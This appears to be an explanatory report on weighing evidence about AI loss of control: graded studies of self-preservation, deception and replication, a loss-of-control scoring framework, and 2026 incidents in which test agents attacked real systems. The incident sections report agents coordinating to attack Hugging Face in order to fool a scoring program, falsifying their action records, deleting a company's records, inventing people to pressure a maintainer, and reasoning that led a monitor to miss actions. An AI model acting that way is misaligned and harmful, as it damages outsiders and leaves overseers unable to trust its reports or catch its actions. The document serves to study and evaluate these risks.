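In their October 2026 review, Uuk and colleagues used these three kinds of validity to grade research on loss of control. They chose 19 studies from a search that ended in August 2025, favouring work that had influenced the debate. They drew on published threat models for eight properties that could help an AI system escape control. Some studies examined more than one property, so the reviewers assessed 25 study-property pairs.

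Three of the researchers independently scored each pair on each kind of validity as "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient", and the majority decided. They then applied a fixed rule:

- If any of the three scores was "insufficient", the result was *speculative*.
- If most were "caution", it was *weakly plausible* when the study found the property and *weakly implausible* when it did not.
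- If at least two were "reasonable" and none "insufficient", it was *highly plausible* or *highly implausible*.

A property received the strongest label that its studies supported, provided that no comparable evidence pointed the other way.

| Property | Meaning | Results for and against | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Making and carrying out plans independently | 3 for | Weakly plausible |
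| Autonomous replication | Creating and maintaining copies of itself | 1 for, 1 against | Speculative |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Pursuing a wrong goal that happened to work well in training | 1 for | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | Changing people's minds | 2 for | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking | Exploiting flaws in a reward or score | 2 for | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | Resisting shutdown | 2 for | Weakly plausible |
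| Situational awareness | Knowing its own nature and circumstances, and acting on that knowledge | 3 for, 3 against | Weakly implausible |
| Strategic deception | Creating false beliefs in order to achieve something else | 6 for, 1 against | Weakly plausible |

Uuk and colleagues grade the overall evidence for loss of control as "weakly plausible". The grade describes the evidence and gives no probability. If researchers had demonstrated a property only in artificial experiments, it would get this grade even if every frontier model had it. Uuk and colleagues did not calculate a combined score for loss of control, because nobody has a validated account of how the eight properties would work together.

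The raters gave none of the 25 pairs a "reasonable" rating for external validity. They rated 24 "caution" and one "insufficient". Uuk and colleagues suspect that good external validity may be unattainable for the most dangerous properties, because no responsible researcher would let a model spread across the real internet to test how far it could go.

That obstacle is real, but it did not prevent stronger verdicts, because the team's rule required only two "reasonable" scores. A study could reach "highly plausible" with good construct and content validity alone. Seven pairs scored "reasonable" for construct validity, but only one of them also did for content validity. That pair was a 2025 study by Phuong and colleagues and its tests of situational awareness. The models failed those tests, so the only "highly" label in the review counts against their having situational awareness. The other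 six pairs needed only better coverage to reach a "highly" label. Researchers can widen a test's coverage inside a laboratory, so this evidence could become considerably stronger without endangering outsiders.

### How replication got its verdict

Two studies of autonomous replication show how the scoring works. Pan and colleagues (2025) reported that AI systems could replicate themselves without human help, while AISI's RepliBench found that models still fell short. The three raters scored them as follows:

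| Study | Construct | Content | External | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Reasonable, reasonable, reasonable | Caution, insufficient, caution | Caution, caution, caution | Weakly plausible |
| RepliBench | Reasonable, reasonable, caution | Caution, insufficient, caution | Caution, caution, caution | Weakly implausible |

Replication counts as speculative under the rule because there is one weak result on each side. But the two results may not conflict, since Pan and colleagues tested a few integrated scenarios and RepliBench tested many separate tasks. A model could copy itself in a simple setting and still fail a bank's identity check.

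The verdict on replication also depends on a narrow scoring decision about RepliBench. The scoring guide gives isolated replication subtasks with no end-to-end test as an example of "insufficient" content validity. RepliBench consists of such subtasks, but only one rater scored it as insufficient. A second such score would have lowered RepliBench to speculative, left Pan and colleagues' result unopposed, and raised replication to weakly plausible.

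Close calls like this were common. All three raters agreed on 45 of the 75 scores, two agreed on 29, and on one all three differed. Any two raters agreed about 73% of the time on average. But 79% of all their ratings were "caution", so raters choosing at random in the same proportions would have agreed about 64% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, a standard measure of agreement, gives the share of the possible improvement over chance that the raters achieved:

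$$\kappa = \frac{0.729 - 0.642}{1 - 0.642} \approx 0.24.$$

Uuk and colleagues call this fair agreement. They also report 0.67 on a measure that works better when one rating is very common. Nearly all disagreements were between neighbouring scores.

The team also considered how stricter or more generous raters might have changed the verdicts. Strict raters would have kept strategic deception at weakly plausible but moved the other five properties with that verdict to speculative. Generous raters would have moved agency and strategic deception to highly plausible. The verdict on situational awareness would have ranged from highly implausible to weakly plausible, so it mostly reflects how strict the raters were.

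The review covers models released up to mid-2025, and some of it is now out of date. Newer models are good at telling test transcripts from real ones, which is one part of situational awareness. Zhou and Freeman have since shown a downloadable model copying itself across a simulated network. Uuk and colleagues anticipated this, and describe their verdicts as a baseline for monitoring, not an upper limit on the risk.

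### Can cheap tests predict more realistic failures?

Most of those studies examined one or two properties at a time. In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to combine many measurements and check whether the total predicts anything. They tested 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and five of Alibaba's Qwen models, and also ran three of the Qwen models with reasoning switched off, making 16 configurations.

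The team used 29 sets of tasks to measure 13 aspects of behaviour, which it grouped into three factors. *Misaligned motive* ($M$) includes power-seeking, self-preservation and sycophancy. *Harm-enabling capability* ($C$) covers working autonomously, hacking, and knowledge relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Monitoring evasion* ($E$) includes deception, sandbagging and sabotage. The team multiplied the three to get a loss-of-control score:

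$$\text{LoC} = M \times C \times E.$$

Multiplying the factors lets a low score on one offset high scores on the others. If each factor ran from 0 to 1, a model with 0.9 for motive, 0.9 for capability and 0.1 for evasion would score 0.081 overall. A model with 0.5 for all three would score higher, at 0.125.

Huang and colleagues then tested the models in 20 longer simulated scenarios, with 20 cases of each. Some involved several AI systems working together to get around a restriction, or one system undermining another. A case counted as a failure only if the agent achieved the harmful goal and GPT-4.1 did not catch it when reading the record afterwards.

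A model's loss-of-control score correlated at 0.84 with its average failure rate, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Comparing scores and failure rates scenario by scenario gave a correlation of 0.57. The score is therefore better at ranking models than at predicting where a particular model will fail. Capability alone did not explain the ranking, since GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro were similarly capable but Gemini failed more often. In the Qwen models, switching on reasoning raised both capability and misaligned motives.

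With only 13 models, the 95% interval for the higher correlation runs from about 0.54 to 0.95. This interval is too narrow if the five Qwen models resemble one another, as models from the same company often do.

The study does fairly well on construct validity, because two different sets of tests largely agree about which models are risky. But Huang and colleagues built each long scenario from one aspect of each factor in their score, so some agreement was likely. It is also unclear whether every aspect belongs in the score. Sycophancy, for example, is excessive eagerness for people's approval, which would be an odd motive for escaping their control.

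It has better content validity than most studies in the earlier review. It covers thirteen aspects, which is a wide range, but leaves out replication. The 20 cases in each scenario differ only in surface details, so the 400 cases cover far fewer than 400 distinct situations.

The weak point is again whether the result holds outside the test. The score predicts failures in simulations that used a single monitor, which was already old when the study appeared. Huang and colleagues call the score a prospective measure of risk, but so far the evidence shows only that shorter tests can predict the results of longer ones. A better check would compare the scores of models that later broke into real systems with those of similar models that did not. None of the 13 models tested broke into real systems in the summer's best-documented incidents.

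### When test agents acted against real systems

In July 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each found that AI agents taking hacking tests had acted against real people or companies. All three had given the agents *capture-the-flag* challenges, in which a hacker proves success by retrieving a secret piece of text from a target computer.

The attack on Hugging Face was by far the largest of these incidents. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a hacking benchmark on 8 July and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 of them set up or joined a shared message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 took part in the attack.

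Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could fool it. Many news reports described the attack as an attempt to steal the test's answers, but the agents could already produce those. Many of the agents had received impossible tasks by mistake, and they wrongly expected the scoring program to reject answers they had not obtained in the intended way. The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they joined it anyway, partly from a general inclination to help the other agents.

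Some agents also found ways to falsify the record of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts that the investigators checked contained falsified entries, all on a small scale. This is worrying for anyone who relies on such records to catch cheating. The investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and looked mainly at events between 7 and 13 July. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but the investigators say they disclosed any removal that was important to their conclusions.

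In its own report, OpenAI blamed very difficult tasks combined with a large budget for working on them. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, the hardest 22% of tasks accounted for 93% of those the agents discussed on the board. OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a worried customer. On 20 July, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible. It has since tightened the isolation of its tests and the monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions. It did not publish the instructions it had given the agents, which makes their behaviour harder to judge.

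Anthropic searched its records after OpenAI's announcement and disclosed three incidents on 30 July, then a fourth in September. They involved seven test runs and four models. Each model was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a faulty set-up had left it connected. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records.

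Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models often wrote that they were in a simulation. In its September assessment, Anthropic withdrew that judgement and called the behaviour misaligned. It blamed *biased reasoning*, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and *recklessness*, a willingness to risk causing harm in order to finish a task.

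Much of the evidence came from replaying the incidents with small changes. In unmodified replays, Opus 4.7 acted against the real company's system about 69% of the time. Adding evidence that the company had existed for years made almost no difference. A notice that access was not permitted cut the figure to 23%, and a firm instruction from the operator cut it to zero. Opus 4.7 treated the company as real but acted as if it had permission. Mythos 5 was more worrying because stronger signs that its surroundings were real led it to mention possible harm more often, but it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable.

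Biased reasoning could also mislead a monitor. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. Monitors usually do better when they can read a model's reasoning, so this result is a reason to run them both with and without it.

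Anthropic could not find a single cause in training. It had trained one version of Mythos 5 on some early exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task can't be done, but it released a version trained without them, which staff found more usable. It now considers leaving the exercises out a mistake. The company has added live monitors and stricter rules for outside testers, and has given METR access for an independent investigation.

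The third case happened at AISI, whose job is to look for dangerous behaviour. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking challenge with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the first alert and found no harm from the actions.

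AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters to measure their full ability. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led agents to conclude that they could solve the challenge only by going outside its limits. But some agents broke the limits even when they had what they needed to solve the challenge within them. AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each test, and is adding live monitoring and checks that tasks are solvable. It published an update on its security changes on 1 October and an investigation into Mythos 5's behaviour on 23 October. A second testing organisation reported similar cases on the same day in August as AISI, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

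### What the incidents add to test results

A capability score can show that a model is able to break into a computer, but the incidents show that some models will break into a stranger's computer when nobody has asked them to and the consequences are real. Researchers could not responsibly have set this up as an experiment.

But the incidents are a poor basis for estimating how often this would happen. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts in which a model might have reached the internet, and the final count was seven harmful runs, or roughly 1 in 20,000. In AISI's tests, Mythos 5 took unauthorised action in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%. Most of Anthropic's transcripts probably contained no comparable opportunity, while AISI's agents all had open internet access and a hard task. AISI's runs also weren't independent, because one agent left instructions that later agents found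 and used.

Anthropic tried to get better estimates by simulating the situation, with a task that could be solved only by going outside the permitted limits. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. These rates are probably higher than a fixed test would produce, because another AI system was actively trying to provoke bad behaviour. The newer models did something severely harmful only after writing, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. This test therefore could not show what they would do if they mistook the real internet for a simulation.

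A milder explanation for all these incidents is careless testing. The testers told the agents to hack, removed the usual safeguards and left a way to reach outsiders. In many cases they also set a task with no proper solution. Anthropic's prompts did not say which systems were off limits. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to give up eight times before or during its attack, but a software fault kept the task running. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried attacks* concludes that models don't necessarily go rogue on their own, but that people can easily set them up to run an attack. If so, the main remedy is to cut test machines off from the internet.

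AISI and Anthropic both accept much of this, but they still treat the incidents as a serious warning. The agents deceived people or falsified records in pursuit of a test score, without being told to, which suggests that they might go further for a more important goal. In several cases only an alert person stopped the agent, and a more capable agent might have fooled that person. Anthropic was reassured that its models had not tried to hide their actions or work with other agents. In AISI's tests, however, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to look harmless after someone challenged it.

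Careless testing gave the agents the opportunity, but whether they took it depended largely on the model. In AISI's challenge, GPT-5.6 Sol acted outside its limits in 1 of 35 runs, and the other five models did so in none of their 44. In Anthropic's recreation, Claude Sonnet 5 did something severely harmful in 12% of runs, compared with 82% for Mythos 5. The problem may extend beyond hacking tests. When Anthropic gave models ordinary software tasks that they could not finish without crossing a boundary, Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in none.

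As far as the investigators could tell, the agents in these incidents were trying to complete their assigned tasks, cheat at them or help other agents cheat. The incidents do not show models pursuing long-term power. People were often slow to notice them. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents about a week after it peaked, and Anthropic found its incidents only by searching old records, in one case seven months later. The incidents are strong evidence that some frontier models will break rules and harm outsiders to finish a hard task, but much weaker evidence about a model that wants to stay out of human control permanently.

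Developers have since added situations like these to their tests, but it is still unclear whether the results hold outside the tests. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. But in simulations that AISI described on 28 September, Astra attempted unauthorised attacks through other people's software more often than earlier OpenAI models. Both findings can be true, because Astra might violate restrictions less often in general but more often in that situation. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

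## Judging a published evaluation and the safety claim built on it

Most people who rely on an evaluation never see a single run. They read a system card or an outside evaluator's post, which presents some of the results and draws a conclusion about risk. Eight questions help a reader judge how well the results support that conclusion:

1. Which version of the model did the testers run?
2. What access did they have?
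3. How long did they have?
4. How hard did they try to bring out the model's full ability?
5. Which people did they compare it with?
6. What result would have counted as dangerous?
7. Who could edit or block the text?
8. What did the company withhold?

### What a bad answer implies

Outside teams often test a model before the company has finished training it. If training continued afterwards, the released model may be more capable than the score suggests, and good behaviour in the tests may not carry over. Testing a version that doesn't refuse requests gives better evidence of ability, but no evidence of how the released product handles a dangerous request.

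Readers should also ask whether the safeguards in the report run everywhere the model does. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to those platforms. Even a thorough test of the filtered product would have provided no evidence about that traffic.

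Testers' access to a model limits what they can find out. With only the ordinary paid interface, they may be unable to tell a refusal from a lack of ability, or to read the reasoning that would reveal cheating. A low score obtained with such limited access is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the ability.

A short testing period has a similar effect, and rate limits, which cap how much an evaluator can use a model at once, make the effect worse. Suppose a full evaluation takes 1,000 runs of four hours each, and the rate limit allows 20 at a time. The runs then take 200 hours, or more than eight days without a break. A team with ten business days, the time METR had with Claude Opus 5.5, could finish the suite once but would not have time to rerun it if it found a faulty setting near the end.

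A good report describes elicitation by giving the scaffold, the token budget and the number of attempts, and by showing whether the score was still rising when testers stopped. The number of attempts alone can change a score greatly. Google DeepMind once reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then recalculated the score with several attempts per task and got about 0.72.

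A score of 60% cannot support a claim of safety or of danger without a suitable baseline for how people do on the same test. Readers need to know who those people were and whether they had the same tools and enough time. The comparison should also fit the threat. To judge whether a model could help novices, testers need to know how novices do with and without it, while to judge whether it could replace the experts who run a laboratory, they need to compare it with experts.

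If a company did not say in advance what result would change its decision, readers can judge how much the test mattered by imagining a score twice as high. If the report would still have allowed the same conclusion, the test probably had little effect on the decision.

A company with the right to remove secrets from an outside evaluator's review can leave gaps in it, but one with the right to block publication can suppress an unfavourable review entirely. Suppose a company commissions ten reviews and blocks the two unfavourable ones. Readers would see eight favourable reviews, perhaps with no redactions, and could not tell from them that any were missing.

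Companies have legitimate reasons to withhold some evidence, such as details that would help an attacker. But readers cannot judge how much a redaction matters unless the evaluator states whether the missing material affected the conclusion. METR stated in its early 2026 report on four companies that, apart from cases noted in the text, none of the companies had redacted anything important to METR's conclusions.

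### Test results without an argument

In 2025, AI companies often didn't state in their reports what result would have counted as dangerous. Critics complained that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published test results and declared their models safe without explaining how the results supported that conclusion.

In OpenAI's biology tests, o3 came close to the maximum score on one of four tests and matched or substantially beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI concluded that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats, but were not there yet. It did not explain how it reached this conclusion from the scores, or what scores would have changed it. It also said its models could not do well enough on professional-level hacking challenges to be dangerous, although its Deep Research tool had solved 70% of them.

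Google DeepMind published Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on six multiple-choice tests related to weapons of mass destruction, with no human scores for comparison. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 generally did better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on three simulated computer networks. Sonnet 3.7 had already passed two of the three, yet Anthropic ruled out dangerous hacking ability in Opus 4. When it released Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic also called one of its biology tests saturated and no longer valid for ruling out danger. In its report on the next generation of models, it said they were below the threshold on that test and did not mention the earlier judgement.

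None of this shows that the models were dangerous. A model can beat experts on written questions about laboratory work and still be unable to guide a novice through it. OpenAI may have had that in mind, but readers can't assess reasoning that it didn't publish. The criticism applies less to Google DeepMind's hacking results, because the scores were low enough to suggest safety even without a stated threshold.

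Anthropic has since started writing out its reasoning. In a 2025 pilot report, it argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible, and it gave METR the redacted and unredacted drafts to review. It published longer risk reports in 2026, and outside reviewers have been able to say which steps they doubt. In its March review of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) found several supporting claims weak. In May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk from automated research was very low, but thought the evidence in the February risk report was inadequate to establish this. METR published an original and an updated version of the May review, and recommends the original because it covers the report as METR first received it. When comparing a review with a company's report, it helps to check that both refer to the same text.

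A written argument may still be too vague to test. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that companies' claims about loss of control are too general for anyone to verify or disprove cleanly, and that no company's public safety claims cover all the important questions.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers catastrophic risks from the company's models between February and July. It rates the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as "low", up from "very low" in February. The report deals mainly with Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model called Model 2, which Anthropic does not plan to release.

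Anthropic supports its rating with eight claims. On capability, it argues that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. On alignment, it argues that the misalignment it knows about would probably do little harm, that severe misalignment affecting everything a model does is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that the expected harm from hidden misalignment that appears only in some contexts is low. On safeguards, it says its precautions would be likely to prevent a catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment, but only "somewhat likely" to prevent one from hidden misalignment in every context. The other two claims are that Anthropic has considered enough threats and that the risk of someone deliberately making a model misaligned is low.

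Because the safeguards are weakest against severe, pervasive and hidden misalignment, Anthropic has to show that this kind is very unlikely. It gives four reasons: its experience with earlier models, its experiments with training processes designed to produce bad behaviour, its examination of how it trained these particular models, and its tests of their alignment. Anthropic itself says that the second and third each make such misalignment only "somewhat unlikely".

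Several moderate pieces of evidence can add up to a strong case if they are independent. If three pieces each cut the odds of misalignment by a factor of 5, together they cut the odds by a factor of 125. But if all three depend on the model not recognising when Anthropic is studying it, a model that does recognise this could undermine all of them at once, and the combined evidence might be little stronger than a single piece. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its argument that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

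Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk.

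These judgements are compatible, because if a model cannot cause a catastrophe, the risk is low whether or not anyone can prove that it is aligned. METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion but gave little credit to much of the argument for it, so a headline saying METR "agreed with Anthropic" would be accurate but misleading.

The eight questions also show how limited the review itself was:

| Question | METR's October review |
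|---|---|
| Version | The models covered by Anthropic's August report, mainly Mythos 5 and Model 2 |
| Access | Anthropic's internal version of the risk report, and nothing else |
| Time | METR calls the review "relatively lightweight" |
| Elicitation | METR relied on Anthropic's account of its own tests |
| Human baseline | METR ran no new tests, so it added no comparison with people |
| Dangerous result | Anthropic mostly states its claims as likelihoods, which a single test result could hardly refute |
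| Editing | Anthropic could block the review or redact any part, but made no redactions |
| Withheld | The public risk report leaves out examples that METR could read |

The withheld examples matter most because they led Jurkovic and colleagues to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report would have been too reassured. Some of the published material also pointed to weaknesses. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a long commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, discusses an instance of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources, and how much the models' written reasoning had been exposed to grading during training, a concern METR had already raised about the 2025 pilot report.

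In response to Anthropic's feedback on its draft, METR made minor wording changes and improved its method, but kept all its conclusions. Anthropic had already conceded some of the points in its own list of limitations. Besides evaluation awareness, it warned that its models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believed, that capabilities and behaviour might change suddenly as models grow, and that some context-dependent misalignment might be more harmful and harder to find than it expected.

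### Why limited capability is a temporary defence

A catastrophe of this kind requires a seriously misaligned model ($M$) that is capable of causing it ($C$) and safeguards that fail to stop it ($F$). The probability is

$$P(\text{catastrophe}) = P(M)\times P(C \mid M)\times P(F \mid M, C),$$

where each later term assumes that the earlier conditions hold. Suppose the evidence cannot show that the chance of serious misalignment is below 30%, or that safeguards would fail less than half the time. (These numbers are only for illustration.) If there is a 1% chance that the model is capable enough, the risk is at most

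$$0.30 \times 0.01 \times 0.50 = 0.15\%.$$

If the next model has a 20% chance of being capable enough, the limit rises to 3%, even though the alignment evidence and the safeguards are no worse. A more capable model may also be better at getting past monitors. If safeguards would fail against it 80% of the time, the limit rises to 4.8%.

The limits of more capable models are also harder to measure. In June, METR did not find an upper bound for Mythos 5, but it did see weaknesses, such as occasionally misreading subtle instructions and choosing poorly what to measure in an open-ended research task. These weaknesses are good reasons to doubt that the model could run a long project alone, but it is harder to base a threshold on them than on a low score.

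Anthropic's own tests have the same problem. In *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report, a security blogger points out that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with noticeably less conviction, because its best task-based tests had become saturated. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If so, Anthropic did not recognise that the threshold had been crossed.

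A judgement based on limited capability therefore needs a date. METR's October review covered models from July or earlier, and by the time it appeared, METR had assessed two newer ones, Claude Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5. At the pace METR reported in November, the length of the software tasks that the best models can finish would have nearly doubled between mid-July and the review.

A safety argument based on a model's limited capabilities is sensible while it holds, because testers can check whether a model can do a task more easily than they can find out what it would do unobserved. But a company that relies on this argument until it fails risks having nothing adequate to replace it. METR's low opinion of the evidence on alignment is a reason to start improving that evidence well before then.

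### What outside evaluators can see, and what they can publish

Five days before METR's review appeared, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. Jurkovic and colleagues began their review before this arrangement and did not have that access.

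An evaluator given more access may be unable to show readers more of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive internal information. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to keep secret.

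The October review had the opposite problem, since Anthropic redacted nothing but METR had seen little. An experienced evaluator with full access is still likely to reach a better conclusion than one who has read a single document. But METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. Readers most need to see evidence like this, because competent people could draw different conclusions from it.

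Cotra, writing personally rather than for METR, wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as they can. Companies could then copy each other's safety methods in enough detail to find out whether they work. Outside scientists, who have less to gain from fast development, could help set standards. Readers could also judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to choose a lenient one. She acknowledges limits, and the investigation of the Hugging Face attack that she helped write explains its methods but leaves out the team's prompts and code.

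Anthropic's reason for secrecy is partly sound, since a detailed account of how a company uses AI in research could help its rivals move faster, which might increase the risk. But this reason does not justify withholding everything a company might like to hide. Rivals would learn little about how to train a better model from a monitor's failure rate, for example. A security team may want to fix a weakness before anyone publishes it, but the company could release the figure after the fix.

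Financial independence is a separate matter. METR takes no payment, but companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI give it free tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as for its assessments. A company that disliked a review could therefore put pressure on METR by offering less access the next time, even if it had no hand in editing the review. METR's public criticism of Anthropic is evidence that this possibility has not stopped it from speaking out. A newer or poorer organisation might find it harder to risk losing access.

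Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. In September it announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, whose staff will work inside Anthropic as evaluators. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that both companies expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. It also acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what such evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. If the evaluators come to depend on Anthropic's share of the money, the arrangement will be hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own standard of independence.

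Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports doubts about both the field's independence and the state of its science. Even a well-funded evaluator with no ties to the company would lack a reliable way to show that a capable model is aligned. Anthropic's August report includes Claude's review of its risk assessment. That review may catch mistakes in the argument, but it is not independent evidence about whether Claude is trustworthy.

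### Reporting standards, European rules and company-wide assessments

Under STREAM, a reporting standard proposed in 2025, developers would explain how each test relates to a threat, how they elicited and scored the model's answers, how people performed, and how the results affected the company's decisions. Its first version covers chemical and biological tests, but the same headings would suit a replication test. If OpenAI had followed it for o3, readers could have seen why beating experts on three biology tests did not mean the model had crossed the threshold. A reporting standard cannot make a test harder, however, so a company could still describe an easy test in full detail.

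AEF-1, a standard from a group of evaluation organisations called the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum terms for access, independence and transparency in outside evaluations. The terms are most useful if evaluators refuse work that falls short of them, because a company can easily replace a single evaluator that objects.

The EU's Code of Practice has more force, since companies use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI law. Developers that sign it agree to have qualified independent evaluators test models that could pose the most serious risks. They are exempt if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they look for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. They must also send the EU's AI Office a report on the model, including their reasons for considering the risk acceptable. The regulator can therefore ask questions that outsiders cannot, but the public may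 see only a summary or nothing at all.

METR proposes regularly assessing a whole company instead of testing before each release. One reason is that the riskiest model may never be released to the public. For example, Model 2 has no product launch to prompt an outside test, but Anthropic's own agents could still do damage inside the company. An assessment at fixed intervals would cover every model in use during the period.

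One question METR asks about a company's incidents is whether training may have suppressed signs of worse misalignment. Incidents could fall because agents are safer or because they hide misbehaviour better. To tell which, an evaluator would need to know what the company rewarded and penalised during training, which no test of the finished model reveals.

After its pilot with four companies, METR did a second round of work from August to October. This approach would resolve questions about version, access and time much better than a ten-day test can. The redactions in November showed that it would not settle questions about editing and withheld evidence. The approach is also voluntary, and METR would be applying a method it designed, so other evaluators should be able to repeat at least part of the work.

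### "I used it for a month and it never did anything worrying"

The same eight questions apply to a claim based on everyday use. Suppose the person making the claim had about 60 conversations with a popular chatbot, two a day.

The user knows the product's name, but probably not which version of the model it ran each day. The user tested a finished product with filters and refusals, perhaps without seeing the model's reasoning. If the 60 conversations were independent, they would be compatible with worrying behaviour in up to about 5% of conversations like these.

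The claim is not supported by any elicitation or human baseline. The user was trying to get work done, so the tasks revealed little about what the model could do with more tools, time and freedom. The user also did not decide beforehand what would count as worrying. If the chatbot had said it had checked a file that it never opened, the user might have called that a glitch, while an evaluator would have recorded a false statement by the model about its own actions.

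The anecdote raises less concern about editing, since no company approved the user's words. The user could also publish all 60 conversations so that other people could look for things the user had missed.

They might miss a lot, judging by Anthropic's search for cases in which its models had broken into real systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the first search missed one of the four incidents because it overlooked a set of transcripts. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts from many kinds of testing and training. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the review found the same four incidents but no others that were as serious. Anthropic had complete records and knew what it was looking for, whereas the user had only 60 conversations and was not looking for incidents.
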